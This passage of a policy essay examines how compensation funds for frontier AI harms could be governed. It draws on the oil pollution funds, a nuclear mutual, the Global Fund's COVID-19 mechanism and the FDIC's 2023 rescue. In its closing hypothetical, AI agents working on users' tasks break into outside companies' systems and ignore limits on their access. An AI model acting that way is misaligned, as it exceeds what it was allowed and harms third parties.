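An AI fund could apply the same rule to emergency spending. After an attack on hospitals, for example, its administrator might fund temporary computer systems for 90 days, then renew the funding by publishing new evidence of need and a cost estimate. After a year, only the legislature could continue the funding.

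### Choosing an interval for AI

Frontier AI can change substantially within months, but a legislature cannot renegotiate a fund that often. Parts of a charter also become outdated at different speeds. A definition of dangerous capabilities may need revising twice a year, while the principle that developers should pay for damage their models cause could last for decades.

| Method | If legislators do nothing | Most suitable for | Main weakness |
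|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry of the whole fund | The fund ends | Experiments, and powers that would be dangerous if permanent | Opponents can end a useful fund by delaying |
| Mandatory review | The fund continues | Technical definitions, thresholds and levy rates | Officials may ignore the findings |
| Expiry of added purposes only | The fund returns to its core purpose | Emergency spending and new programmes | People may dispute what counts as an addition |

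The best way to protect a compensation fund against mandate expansion is to make added purposes expire. Supporters of each new use must then prove its value again, without putting the original beneficiaries at risk. Three years would usually be long enough to show whether a new programme works, if counted from its first payment rather than from the law's passage. The legislature should vote on each added purpose separately. Congress put the 2019 terrorism insurance extension into a large spending law, where few members could have opposed it without opposing the rest of the law.

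The charter has to list the fund's original uses clearly enough for an auditor to recognise an addition. It should also apply the time limit to new interpretations, or administrators could avoid the limit by describing a new use as part of an old one. Under such a rule, the Treasury's 2016 guidance on cyber insurance would have lapsed after three years unless Congress had confirmed it.

The core of the fund needs regular review more than an end date. An independent body could review the technical definitions every six months, the levy every year and the whole fund every five years. A serious incident could bring the next review forward. The reviewers should be able to recommend covering more companies or losses as well as fewer, so that the process does not favour those who pay the levy.

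A review also needs a consequence, which could be a requirement that the legislature vote on the five-yearly recommendations within six months. If no proposal won a majority, the fund would continue on its existing terms. Opponents would be guaranteed a chance to argue for closing the fund, but could not close it by blocking the vote.

A short fixed expiry makes more sense for an experimental research programme, because nobody loses compensation if it ends, but the charter should still let the fund finish paying grants it has already awarded. A three-year safety study that loses its funding after two years may produce nothing useful, and researchers who expect this will propose only short projects.

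## Choosing who decides on claims, grants and changes of purpose

A review achieves little unless somebody has the power to act on it. Charters have to assign three powers that are easy to confuse: deciding claims, interpreting the fund's purpose and changing that purpose. In the invented cyberattack on small businesses, a claims officer decides whether the attack destroyed a particular garage's records. Whoever interprets the purpose decides, for example, whether lost trade counts as a "loss of property". Changing the purpose would mean adding a new use for the money, such as retraining people who lost their jobs when the garages closed.

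If the same officials decide on claims, grants and changes of purpose, one hard case can change what the whole fund covers. An official who interprets the wording too broadly to help one garage then has to treat 400,000 other businesses the same way, even though no one has estimated the cost.

The table shows which way each decision-maker tends to push a mandate. The funds described so far include exceptions to most of these tendencies.

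| Who decides | Single claims or grants | Interpreting the purpose | Changing the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Wider, because members want to help their own constituents | Wider, when voters think officials are refusing too many claims | Wider after a disaster or when the budget is short |
| Minister | Towards the government's current priorities | Either way, as with the vaccine injury table | Towards programmes the government already has to pay for |
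| Independent board | Close to the charter if its rules are clear | Slowly wider, as one decision leads to the next | Wider, because new work brings staff and standing |
| Payers | Narrower | Narrower, if each new use raises their bills | Narrower, or towards services for themselves |
| Courts | Towards whichever side has the better evidence | Wider if the wording is vague | No formal power, but a ruling can force a change |

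Levy payers are the only group with a steady reason to keep a fund's mandate narrow, and a fixed levy rate removes much of that reason. Judges lack it because they hear one claimant at a time and do not have to raise the money. A sensible starting point is to let claims officers decide single cases, a board interpret the fund's purpose and the legislature change it. The international funds for oil spills work in much this way, except that their purpose is set by treaty instead of statute.

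### How the oil pollution funds divide the work

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) pay for damage when a tanker spills crude or heavy fuel oil in a member country. The shipowner's insurer normally pays first, up to a limit based on the size of the ship, and the funds cover further losses up to a second limit. They have paid £823 million since 1978, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

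The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of such oil by sea in a year. Most of the levy is raised in response to actual spills. In November 2025, for example, the main fund decided to collect £15 million for a 2024 spill in Singapore and nothing for seven other incidents.

Oil companies pay the levy, but governments control the fund. An assembly of all 123 member states sets the policy, the budget and the levy. A committee of 15 states rules on which kinds of claim qualify. Seven of its members must come from the 11 states that receive the most oil, and eight from the rest. Oil and shipping associations can attend and speak, but not vote. A director and 26 staff handle the claims with the help of local experts, following a published claims manual. The staff can propose changes to the manual, but only the assembly can approve them. A working group of member states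 also examined four proposed amendments in 2012 before they went to the assembly (IOPC Funds, 2012).

Claims often come from states other than those whose companies pay the levy. India received 17 per cent of the oil that counted towards the levy in 2024, while Trinidad and Tobago received none. Yet the main fund has paid almost TT$44 million for a 2024 spill in Trinidad and Tobago from a barge with no insurer and no confirmed owner.

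Other states, such as Italy, have both large importers and a history of spills. A government that argues for generous rules after a spill on its own coast knows that its companies will help pay under the same rules after the next spill elsewhere. AI developers that pay into a compensation fund would seldom also be claimants, so they would have less reason to consider claimants' interests as well as their own.

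### The Soviet formula

In February 1979 the tanker Antonio Gramsci ran aground off Ventspils, in Soviet Latvia, and lost about 5,000 tonnes of crude oil. The Soviet government claimed £33.4 million for ecological damage, according to the IOPC Funds' record of their March 1980 decision. The figure came from a formula in Soviet law based on the amount of oil collected in Soviet waters. The formula did not require proof that anyone had lost income or that the government would spend the money on restoring the sea.

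The Soviet Union had not joined the fund and could claim only from the shipowner. But Sweden, a member, was also claiming from the shipowner, as Joe Nichols, then the funds' deputy director, explained in *Scope of Compensation for Environmental Damage Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention* (2004). If the shipowner owed at most £10 million and Sweden's losses were £10 million, Sweden alone could recover everything from the shipowner. If a Soviet claim of £30 million, calculated by a formula, shared that money in proportion, Sweden would get only £2.5 million from the shipowner, and the fund would have to pay the other £7.5 million.

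In October 1980 the assembly voted unanimously not to base compensation on "an abstract quantification of damage calculated in accordance with theoretical models". A working group then added that claimants must have a right to claim under national law and must have suffered a "quantifiable economic loss". The assembly endorsed both conditions. The IOPC Funds' *1981 Annual Report* records that the fund paid Sweden about £9.2 million in January 1981.

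The resolution discouraged at least one member from claiming. After a 1987 spill in Indonesia, its government asked about compensation for damage to the marine environment, learned of the resolution and did not submit a claim. A state that has accepted a limit has good reason to hold others to it, and the IOPC Funds' *Claims Relating to Damage to the Marine Environment* (1991) describes how Indonesia later opposed paying Italy for similar damage.

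After the tanker Haven exploded off Genoa in 1991, Italy's claim included 100 billion lire, about £45 million, for environmental damage, but Italy did not describe the damage or explain the figure. The shipowner and the fund together could pay at most about £49 million for the whole spill, and about 1,200 Italian claimants had come forward. Paying that much for environmental damage could have sharply reduced what was left for fishermen and hotel owners.

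The rule's drawback is that the funds pay nothing when oil kills life on a stretch of seabed that nobody fishes and nobody can restore. They also refuse to pay people who cannot enjoy a polluted beach, because the inconvenience causes no financial loss (IOPC Funds, 2019). *Definition and Valuation of Compensable Environmental Damage* describes a growing view that purely environmental losses deserve compensation even though they are hard to measure.

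An AI fund could face the same choice after a theft of personal data. At $50 per stolen record, a theft of 200 million records would lead to a $10 billion claim before anyone had shown a loss. The charter could instead have the fund pay for actual losses from fraud, the cost of replacing documents and help for people at risk. If legislators want to compensate people for the loss of privacy itself, they should set the amount in the charter and cap the total, so that a later formula cannot use up the fund.

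The oil funds' members wrote their rule into the 1992 conventions, which limit payment for environmental damage, apart from lost profits, to the cost of reasonable restoration measures that have been or will be taken. In 2000 a working group considered allowing theoretical models and paying states for harm to collective property. It rejected both proposals because they went beyond the conventions' definition of damage. Until 1992 the assembly could have reversed its policy with another resolution, but now it would need new treaty text.

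### Where coverage grew

The funds became much more generous about lost income. Their original treaty defined pollution damage as loss or damage caused by contamination, which left open how indirect a loss could be. At first, people whose property was clean could claim only if they depended directly on the coast or sea for their earnings, as fishermen and seaside hoteliers do. After large spills off Spain in 1992 and Shetland in 1993, the committee asked instead for a link of "reasonable proximity" between the contamination and the loss.

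The IOPC Funds' *Criteria for the Admissibility of Claims for Compensation* (1994) reviews the decisions that followed. Fish processors in Shetland qualified because the spill had cut off their supplies. So did an ice manufacturer whose customers had stopped harvesting salmon, and a company that made boxes for processed fish. But the committee rejected claims from a London trader who normally bought nearly half his salmon from a farm in the closed area, and from a sales organisation that had lost its commission.

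It also refused claims from workers who had lost their jobs or moved to part-time work, reasoning that their losses came from their employers' losses. Some governments objected that this hurt the weakest people. They had a point, since a box manufacturer could recover its lost profit while a laid-off worker in the fish plant got nothing. The decision kept claims from extending to everyone who depended on a worker's wages, but it excluded the claimants with the least influence.

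Governments also widened the meaning of "preventive measures". The treaty's drafters had in mind steps to prevent physical damage, such as containing the oil. Måns Jacobsson, who directed the funds for 22 years, recalled at the *Special Session to Commemorate the 1971 Fund* (2015) that the funds also agreed in principle to pay for steps to prevent lost income. He thought it fortunate that the treaty contained few precise definitions, because governments could adapt it as they gained experience.

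That is a fair defence of what the funds did, but it would be risky to model a charter on it. The governments that interpreted the oil funds' rules nearly always decided by consensus, and their own industries would pay. In 1994 the assembly approved general criteria for economic losses, which went into a new edition of the claims manual in 1995. An administrator working from vague wording without such checks could expand a mandate much faster.

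The main fund expanded its payments for environmental restoration more carefully. Nichols describes criteria that the assembly largely endorsed and added to the manual in 2002. Restoration work should significantly speed up natural recovery, be technically feasible and cost a reasonable amount for what it achieves. It can take place some distance from the damaged area if it helps that area recover. The fund can also pay for a scientific study after a major spill, even if the study finds no lasting harm. These rules let the fund do more for the environment but still tie each payment to actual work.

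The Supplementary Fund, created by a 2003 protocol, increased the amount available without changing the kinds of loss covered. European governments had proposed a regional fund after the Erika spill, and the assembly responded by designing an extra layer of compensation that any member of the main fund could join. The Supplementary Fund brings the total available for one spill to as much as $1 billion. Only 34 states have joined, and it has never paid a claim.

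Companies in the other member states do not pay for this extra protection. Each state that joins is treated as receiving at least a million tonnes of oil a year, even if it receives none, so a country with a vulnerable coast and few imports would still share the cost. An AI fund could offer a similar layer to states or industries that want higher limits, instead of making every payer finance them.

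### When national courts disagree

National judges can disagree with the assembly's interpretation of the treaty. After the Patmos spill off Sicily in 1985, Italy claimed compensation for damage to the sea without explaining how it had calculated the amount. The first court rejected the claim because Italy did not own its territorial waters and had not lost any money. An appeal court disagreed. It treated the environment as a single asset, separate from the fish and beaches within it, and said that judges could set a fair sum even if the damage could not be valued at market prices.

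The appeal court awarded Italy compensation, but the shipowner's share covered all the accepted claims, so the fund paid nothing. It therefore had no right to appeal to Italy's highest court, even though the ruling contradicted its policy. An AI fund's charter should let the fund appeal rulings on what its mandate means, even when it owes nothing.

A court in Genoa took a similar view of the Haven spill. It estimated the environmental damage that the clean-up had not repaired at about a third of the clean-up's cost. The parties settled in 1999 before a higher court could decide the question, and the fund's payment did not include environmental damage.

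Spain's Supreme Court awarded €1.44 billion in 2018 for the sinking of the tanker Prestige, including environmental damage, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2023). But the court had already ruled that the oil fund was liable only up to the treaty limit. Such a cap protects a fund's balance when the fund cannot control how judges define a loss.

Russian authorities still use formulas to calculate environmental damage. In 2008 the committee noted that one of Russia's claims for an earlier spill broke the treaty's rule, according to the IOPC Funds' record of that decision. After two tankers were wrecked near the Kerch Strait in December 2024, Russian courts ordered their owners to pay more than 84.9 billion roubles for damage to the sea, Caucasian Knot reports. In March 2026 a regional court upheld an official method used to calculate another 34.2 billion roubles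 of damage to wildlife, according to Caucasian Knot's *Volgatransneft failed to challenge the method for calculating damages* (2026). These rulings were against companies, not the oil fund.

Jacobsson acknowledged that courts had sometimes rejected the funds' reading of the treaty, but said they had mostly accepted it. An AI fund created by one country could avoid much of this trouble by naming a single court to hear disputes about what its charter means. Claimants could still bring ordinary disputes about evidence and amounts to local courts.

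### A mutual owned by its payers

The operators of US nuclear power stations fund, own and control Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures them against damage to their own plants and the cost of long shutdowns. NEIL can charge them extra if losses are unusually large. Advocates of a mutual insurer for frontier AI developers see it as a model.

Owners who pay each other's losses have a strong reason to check claims. Suppose five AI developers own a mutual insurer and share all losses equally, and one claims $100 million for sales lost during a model recall. Paying the claim would take $20 million from each developer, so the other four would probably insist that the policy did not cover lost sales.

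They would be less strict if they all expected to need the cover. If each developer expected one such recall every ten years, each would pay in about as much as it received. All five might then welcome the new benefit, even if it used up money meant for catastrophes. Owners who are good at stopping a benefit for one member may therefore still readily expand the mandate when it suits them all.

A mutual has other tools besides refusing claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several that insurers use to reduce losses, including higher premiums for riskier customers, inspections, safety standards and research. But insurance also makes customers less careful, because somebody else will pay for part of the damage. The mutual improves safety only if its tools reduce risk by more than this carelessness increases it. Trout notes that some insurers have failed to achieve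 this because they charged too little for risk to win business or encouraged customers to treat safety requirements as a formality.

For frontier AI, Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers only catastrophic risks. Without rivals, this insurer would not have to lower its standards to keep customers. Trout would make insurance compulsory and would not let a developer meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer owned by the one company it covers. No one outside that company would have money at stake in the captive or a reason to question its claims.

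In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose that a mutual enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements negotiated by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. All three work for a company that underwrites AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the subject as well as relevant experience.

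The nuclear model is weakest on harm to outsiders. When NEIL pays for a damaged plant, the claimant is one of NEIL's owners. A separate system, Price-Anderson, covers people injured in nuclear accidents. An AI mutual that covered developers' liability would be paying people with no vote in it, such as the patients of a hospital that an AI agent had attacked. Members who scrutinize one another's claims would have an equally strong reason to resist the patients' claims.

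A serious AI accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, which gives member developers a reason to find the cause but also a reason to keep the findings private. Developers also compete with one another much more directly than most nuclear operators do, so one might hide a weakness from a review panel that included its rivals, or the rivals might use the panel to exclude a new competitor.

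If insurance were compulsory and only one mutual offered it, a developer that was refused cover would go out of business. An independent appeals body should therefore be able to review refusals. The mutual should also have to send its incident reports to a regulator, and people outside the mutual should be able to claim through a body that its members do not control.

### Testing the voting rules

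Payers should have some seats on a fund's board because they know their business and notice unnecessary costs. They should not have a majority. But a minority can still have a veto if the charter requires a large majority to change the purpose:

*votes needed to block a change = all votes − votes needed to pass it + 1*

Suppose a board has nine members, with three chosen by payers, three by groups representing likely claimants and three with no ties to either.

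| Votes needed to change the purpose | Votes that can block it | Can the three payers block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | No |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | No |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | Yes |

Six votes would be the best rule for this board. It would stop a change that only claimants and two independent members wanted, but payers could not block a change without the support of at least one other member. The same threshold should apply to narrowing the purpose, or payers could remove cover more easily than claimants could add it. If only a legislature can change the charter, the board could vote on whether to recommend the change.

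A supermajority rule achieves little if a simple majority can get the same result by interpreting the charter. The oil funds normally decided by consensus, which is stricter than any supermajority, but they still came to cover many more types of economic loss because governments treated each new type as a question of what the treaty already meant. An AI fund's charter should therefore require a supermajority for any interpretation expected to cost more than a set amount. Officials could still settle smaller questions quickly.

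Choosing claimants' representatives is harder, because nobody knows who will be hurt in a future disaster. Patients' groups, trade unions and small business associations can reasonably stand in for future victims. A union representative could have argued for the fish plant workers in 1993, although the committee might still have refused them. Organised groups may prefer spending money now to keeping a reserve for later victims, which is one reason to include independent members. Neither payers nor claimants' representatives should vote on individual claims.

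A cost estimate has to include later groups that could claim on the same grounds as the first. Suppose a proposal would pay 5,000 laid-off workers an average of $8,000 each after a major incident, or $40 million in total. If 15,000 workers at supplier companies could then make the same argument, the cost would rise to $160 million. The estimate should include both figures, and someone whose budget does not depend on the result should prepare it. Its assumptions matter as much as its author's independence, as the first estimate for black lung benefits showed.

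The oil funds are good evidence for publishing reasons. Indonesia could see why a claim would fail, and governments could compare a new case with earlier ones. Their *Record of Decisions of the November 2025 Sessions* sets out objections and disagreements as well as results. It also lists India's proposal to call a conference to revise the main fund's treaty. India's companies receive more of the oil than any other member's, so other governments and the public can see when a major payer wants to change the rules. However, each published approval gives the next claimant a precedent. Explaining refusals just as fully, and stating the limits of the principle, would reduce this problem.

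Conflict-of-interest rules should cover people who oversee the fund as well as those who spend its money. No state can serve more than two consecutive terms on the oil funds' committee, and a state that is behind with its oil reports or payments cannot be elected. Member states nominate six of the seven people on the funds' audit body, but the seventh must be a financial expert with no connection to the organisation (IOPC Funds, 2026).

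An AI fund would need stricter rules, because so few companies would pay for it. A developer's representative should not vote on a grant to test that developer's model or a rival's. With five developers, this rule would exclude all their representatives from most decisions on model testing. It would be simpler to keep developers off the grants panel and let them comment in writing on technical questions.

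### The AI Safety Fund under an industry body

The AI Safety Fund has become a small test of these rules since the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, took over its management. Developers and philanthropists, such as the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, both contributed to the fund, so both have an interest in how the money is spent.

On its page about the fund, the Frontier Model Forum does not explain who chooses the grants, whether member companies or other donors have votes, or how it handles conflicts of interest. It may have good internal rules on these, but an outside researcher thinking of applying for a grant to test a member's model cannot tell from the page whether that company could influence the decision.

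The change of administrator has not been shown to affect which research gets money. The Forum plans to concentrate on narrower projects, which might reflect tighter industry control but might equally be a sensible way to use the small sum that remains. There is also no sign that developers had asked for more control before the previous administrator closed.

The fund is probably too small for statistics to settle the question. If it makes eight more grants and none of them tests a member's model, that could be due to chance or to who applied. A list of the topics it turned down, with brief reasons, would be much more informative, as would a rule that researchers can publish unfavourable results without the Forum's permission.

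The Forum could also let three outside experts with no financial ties to its members choose the grants. It could still check that each project they chose fits the fund's purpose, but would have to publish its reasons for rejecting any of them. For a fund of this size, that would be cheaper than creating a full board with seats for every interest.

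## Widening a mandate on purpose

Good rules on who decides can stop a mandate from widening by accident. A charter also needs a way to widen the mandate deliberately, because its drafters may have left out something important. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria widened its mandate in 2020 by opening a temporary programme for COVID-19. US bank regulators widened theirs over a weekend in March 2023 by protecting deposits above the insurance limit. In both cases, new money paid for most of the change, but it was hard to keep the change temporary.

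### The case for expansion and the reply

Legislators write a fund's first charter when they know least about the harm. They cannot list injuries that appear only later, such as the cancers that appeared years after September 11th. The harms from frontier AI are harder to predict than those from toxic dust because the models keep changing.

Narrow wording also excludes people for reasons unrelated to their losses. For example, a threshold of 50 victims leaves out a family hurt in an incident with 49.

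Creating a new body for each new harm would leave the old charter unchanged, but victims would have to wait while the new body hired staff and wrote rules. The Global Fund already had staff and rules when COVID-19 arrived. Its inspector general's *Audit of the COVID-19 Response Mechanism 2021* (2022) found that in 2020 the Global Fund had turned money into approved grants faster than comparable mechanisms launched that year. Separate bodies also duplicate costs. If a claims office costs $12 million a year however many claims it receives, three funds with their own offices spend $36 million a year before they pay any victims.

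A charter that is too hard to amend can encourage drift, because officials with no open way to help deserving claimants will be tempted to stretch the existing wording.

The objection to widening a mandate is that the original claimants and payers bear the cost of a change they did not accept. Suppose a fund has $600 million and owes its existing claimants the same amount. If legislators admit new claimants with losses of $300 million and add no money, everyone receives two-thirds of what they lost. In a catastrophe fund, the people who lose most may be future victims, who are not there to object. Payers also have a grievance, because a developer that set its prices based on the old levy cannot charge last year's customers more.

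Paying for a wider mandate with new money meets most of the claimants' objection. It meets the payers' objection only if those who provide the money caused the new harm, gained from the change or agreed to pay. The Global Fund's donors agreed to pay, while US banks had to pay because regulators judged that they had gained from the change.

### The Global Fund's COVID-19 window

The Global Fund spends more than $5 billion a year on its three diseases. Most of its money comes from governments, which pay from general taxes rather than a levy.

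In April 2020 the Global Fund's board created a temporary COVID-19 Response Mechanism. The founding decision, *Additional Support for Country Responses to COVID-19* (2020), allowed countries to spend the money on controlling COVID-19, on adapting their HIV, tuberculosis and malaria programmes, and on strengthening laboratories, supply chains and other parts of their health systems. The board argued that an uncontrolled pandemic would derail the Fund's original work. The argument had some merit, since the number of people newly diagnosed with tuberculosis fell by 18 per cent between 2019 and 2020 and the number of HIV tests fell by 22 per cent, according to the 2022 audit.

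The initial $500 million came from the Fund's own available money, which might otherwise have gone to the three diseases. In March 2021 the United States pledged about $3.5 billion more. The board then adopted the Global Fund's *Second Extension of C19RM and Operational Flexibilities*, which directed additional public pledges that year to the COVID-19 mechanism. One stated aim was to safeguard the $14 billion already raised for the three diseases. The board also required monthly public reports, voted on the largest country awards itself, and kept the mechanism's running costs out of the Fund's ordinary budget.

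These donors knew what they were paying for, but levy payers often do not when a mandate widens. Grants through the mechanism totaled $757 million in 2020 and $3.2 billion in 2021.

The board extended it five times.

| Board decision | Last date for awards | Last date for spending | Limit on running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 30 September 2020 | 30 June 2021 | Existing budget |
| September 2020 | 15 April 2021 | No change | No percentage set |
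| March 2021 | 31 March 2022 | 31 December 2023 | 3% of the money |
| December 2021 | 31 March 2023 | No change | 3% |
| November 2022 | 30 June 2023, with later top-ups possible | 31 December 2025 | 4.5% |
| January 2025 | No change | 31 December 2026, for selected programmes only | 5% |

Some of the extra time was unavoidable. By 30 June 2021, the original spending deadline, countries had used only about 47 per cent of the 2020 money, though the auditors warned that this figure was imprecise. They traced much of the delay to problems with buying and delivering supplies.

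In November 2022, the board moved the spending deadline back by two years so that countries could invest in health systems and preparedness for future pandemics. It recognised that their priorities were shifting from the emergency to these longer-term needs (Global Fund, *Extension of the COVID-19 Response Mechanism (C19RM)*, 2022). Health systems had been on the list of permitted uses since 2020, so the formal purpose changed little. But a Global Fund (2023) update shows that three-quarters of the early investment had gone on controlling COVID-19. The public health emergency ended in May 2023, more than three and a half years before the final spending deadline.

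The last extension was stricter. Under the Global Fund's *Limited Extension of COVID-19 Response Mechanism Investments* (2025), only programmes selected by the Fund's staff could continue through 2026, and the rest had to finish by the end of 2025. In February 2026, the Fund's *Report of the Executive Director* (2026) described the mechanism as largely complete and closing that year. The mechanism's 2026 budget for running costs was $17.5 million, less than half of what it spent on them in 2024.

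### Effects on the three diseases

Evaluators have reached different conclusions about whether the mechanism protected the Fund's original work. The Global Fund's *COVID-19 Response Mechanism (C19RM) 1.0* (2023), an independent evaluation of the period to June 2021, found no systematic evidence that the money had limited the fall in services for the three diseases, but it found many individual examples of programmes that had used the money to keep care going. Early monitoring was too weak to settle the question.

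A later independent review, the Global Fund's *Strategic Review 2023* (2024), was more positive. It called the mechanism's contribution to limiting the damage "considerable", and its statistical analysis found that countries where the mechanism spent more had done better at maintaining HIV treatment. The spending may not have been the cause, because a well-run health ministry may be good at both spending grants and keeping patients on treatment. The finding also does not show what the first $500 million would have achieved if the Fund had spent it directly on the three diseases. The Global Fund (2025) listed a final evaluation as ongoing in October 2025.

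The separate account later protected the temporary purpose better than the permanent one. In 2025, when the Fund could no longer rely on donors to pay everything they had pledged, it cut country budgets for its core grants by $1.43 billion, or about 11 per cent. The Fund applied the cuts only to core grants and expected approved COVID-19 activities to continue, according to guidance reproduced in a presentation by EECA Platform (2025). It had reasonable grounds for this, since donors had given much of the money in the separate account for COVID-19 work and stopping half-finished projects would have wasted some of it, but people with HIV might have chosen differently. A fund's charter can specify in advance whether a temporary programme shares in cuts to core grants.

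Closing the mechanism also has drawbacks. The Fund's total investment in health systems fell from a record $2.7 billion in 2024 to about $1.8 billion in 2025, partly because the COVID-19 money was running out. According to a Global Fund performance report, progress on pandemic preparedness is slowing, and the loss of this money may slow it further.

The mechanism was a response to one emergency, but a modest part of the new purpose will outlast it. Devex reported that some experts thought the Fund was the best organisation to take on future pandemics, because it already worked on infectious diseases and reached local communities. The Global Fund's *Annual Financial Report 2025* shows that its strategy for 2023–2028 now lists a contribution to pandemic preparedness as an "evolving objective". A Fund official told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that AIDS, tuberculosis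 and malaria remained its mandate. This is compatible with the strategy, whose primary goal is still to end the three diseases.

### US deposit insurance in March 2023

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays customers of failed US banks, normally up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Banks pay for this insurance through regular assessments.

On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. Regulators closed it the next morning and closed Signature Bank in New York two days later. About nine-tenths of the deposits at the two banks were above the insurance limit, and many belonged to companies that needed the money for wages. On 12 March the government announced that it would protect every depositor at both banks, but not the shareholders.

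The law requires the FDIC to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank, unless doing so would seriously harm the wider economy. To use this exception, the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must each recommend it by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury Secretary must approve it after consulting the president. The FDIC must then recover the loss through a special assessment, taking into account who benefited. Banks therefore had some warning, years before 2023, that they might have to pay for a rescue like this.

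In November 2023, the FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured deposits had cost $16.3 billion. It planned to collect this over two years, starting in 2024:

*yearly charge = 0.134% × (uninsured deposits at the end of 2022 − $5 billion)*

A bank with $25 billion in uninsured deposits would owe $26.8 million a year, or $53.6 million in all, while one with $4 billion would owe nothing. The FDIC expected 114 banking organisations to pay, and those with more than $50 billion in assets to provide over 95 per cent of the money. The final loss depended on what the failed banks' assets sold for, so the FDIC could stop collecting early or continue longer. In December 2025 it lowered the rate for the last planned quarter to avoid collecting too much.

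Uninsured deposits are a sensible measure of who gained, because the banks that held the most of them were most at risk from a wider run. Because the bills were based on 2022 figures, banks could not reduce them by moving deposits afterwards. But the customers of the two failed banks gained the most and paid nothing, while well-run banks with many corporate customers paid heavily for other banks' mistakes.

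Critics argue that large depositors now expect the same treatment next time. If so, they have less reason to check whether a bank is sound, and the bank can take more risks with their money. Days after the rescue, Senator James Lankford asked Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen whether community banks in Oklahoma would get the same protection. Yellen replied that it would depend on whether a failure threatened the wider system. Lankford worried that depositors would therefore move their money to the largest banks.

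Later bank failures suggest that Lankford was at least partly right. When First Republic Bank failed in May 2023, JPMorgan Chase took over all its deposits and no depositor lost money, although the government did not use the exception. When the First National Bank of Lindsay, a small Oklahoma bank, failed in October 2024, the FDIC initially gave customers only half of their money above the insurance limit. The formal limit is the same for both banks, but a depositor could reasonably conclude that money is safer in a big one.

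The special assessment does little to correct this expectation, because banks pay it after a rescue rather than in advance for the chance of one. In a May 2023 report, the FDIC favoured much higher insurance limits for business payment accounts, a change Congress would have to approve. Depositors would then know what the insurance covered, and banks would pay for the extra protection every year.

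### Seven steps for a deliberate change

A charter can set out a procedure that answers the objections to each of these decisions:

1. Show the gap. Supporters of the change should identify who is losing money or health, which wording excludes them, and why insurance, the courts or another programme will not help.
2. Estimate the cost. The estimate should include running costs, the next group likely to ask, and the cost if the same thing happens again.
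3. Name the payer. The charge should fall on those who caused the harm or gained from the change, in shares that they cannot alter afterwards. If taxpayers are to pay, the proposal should make this clear.
4. Open a separate account. If the new programme needs starting money from the core fund, it should borrow the money and repay it on a fixed date. The Global Fund's first $500 million was not a loan.
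5. Protect existing claims. The core fund should keep its full reserve, and the proposal should specify who takes the first cut if money runs short.
6. Set an end date. An extension should need a new vote and new evidence, and any change in how the money is used should need a vote of its own. That would have split the Global Fund's November 2022 decision into two.
7. Decide in public. The legislature should publish the estimate, the objections and the votes before anyone receives permanent rights.

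An emergency may leave no time for all seven steps. In March 2023, bank regulators had one weekend to act before many companies would have been unable to pay their staff. They could act quickly without leaving the cost to taxpayers because the law already specified who could approve the exception and how to recover the money. An AI fund's charter could do the same for a first payment of limited size, and require the full procedure within 90 days for anything more.

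Some expansions don't need the whole procedure. If a state or industry only wants a higher limit for the same kind of loss, an optional extra layer like the oil Supplementary Fund may be enough.

### A mass-casualty fund and smaller cyber losses

A hypothetical fund exists to compensate people injured by AI systems, and the families of those killed, in incidents with more than 50 victims. Five developers pay it a total of $100 million a year. It has a balance of $900 million and a target reserve of $800 million, and it has never paid a claim.

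Over six weeks, AI agents working on ordinary tasks for their users break into the systems of outside companies. Nobody is hurt, but 90,000 small businesses lose an average of $4,000 each in repairs and lost records. They ask the fund for help.

The gap is smaller than it first appears. If insurance fully covers 27,000 of the businesses, the other 63,000 still have $252 million in losses, an average of $4,000 each. They could sue, but few would hire a lawyer to recover that amount.

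Checking claims at $200 each would bring the cost to about $265 million. The fund might next cover 120,000 customers of the affected businesses, who lost an average of $1,500 each while their suppliers' systems were down. That would raise the total to about $469 million. Repeated break-ins matter even more, because a similar one every two years would cost over $130 million a year even without covering those customers, which is more than the fund's entire levy.

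The developers whose agents broke in should pay. If server records trace 70 per cent of the losses to particular agents, the developers of those agents would owe about $185 million. All five developers could share the other $80 million according to their revenue from agents in the previous year, so that none could reduce its share by reporting less revenue later.

The fund would pay these claims from a separate account. It could lend the account its $100 million surplus, which is enough to pay each of the 63,000 businesses $1,500 immediately ($94.5 million in total). The rest of the payments would have to wait until the developers' money came in. The core reserve would stay at $800 million, and developers would still have to repay the loan on time if a mass-casualty event happened in the meantime.

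The new cover would apply only to break-ins during those six weeks. Businesses would have a year to claim. The account would close after two years, and any money left over would go back to the developers in proportion to what they had paid. The legislature would vote in public on this text and could not attach it to another bill.

Supporters of the change can argue that the fund exists because AI developers should pay for damage their systems cause, and that its drafters chose deaths and injuries because those were the harms they could imagine. They can add that a garage owner who did nothing wrong should not bear the cost of another company's experiment. Paying these claims could also make a disaster less likely, because the records would help identify agents that ignore limits on their access long before one does so in a hospital. A fund that holds $900 million while people harmed by its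 industry go unpaid may also lose the public support it needs to survive.

Opponents can reply that small cyber losses are frequent, while the disasters the fund was built for may not happen for decades. Staff would spend almost all their time on cyber claims, and businesses and their trade associations would soon learn how to press for more. After a few renewals, the fund would be mainly a cyber insurer, with some duties towards disaster victims. Businesses that expected payment might stop buying insurance or fixing known flaws in their software. If the problem is that suing costs too much, legislators could let businesses bring a joint claim against the developers without changing the fund.

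For this one episode, the temporary account is the better choice if the developers can repay the loan. The businesses could not have foreseen the break-ins, and the disaster reserve stays intact. Permanent cover is harder to justify as long as small businesses can buy insurance against this kind of loss at a reasonable price. If insurers excluded damage by AI agents from ordinary policies, the case for permanent cover would be much stronger, but the claims would then be large and frequent enough to justify a cyber fund with its own levy and reserve.

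## Testing a draft charter and watching for drift

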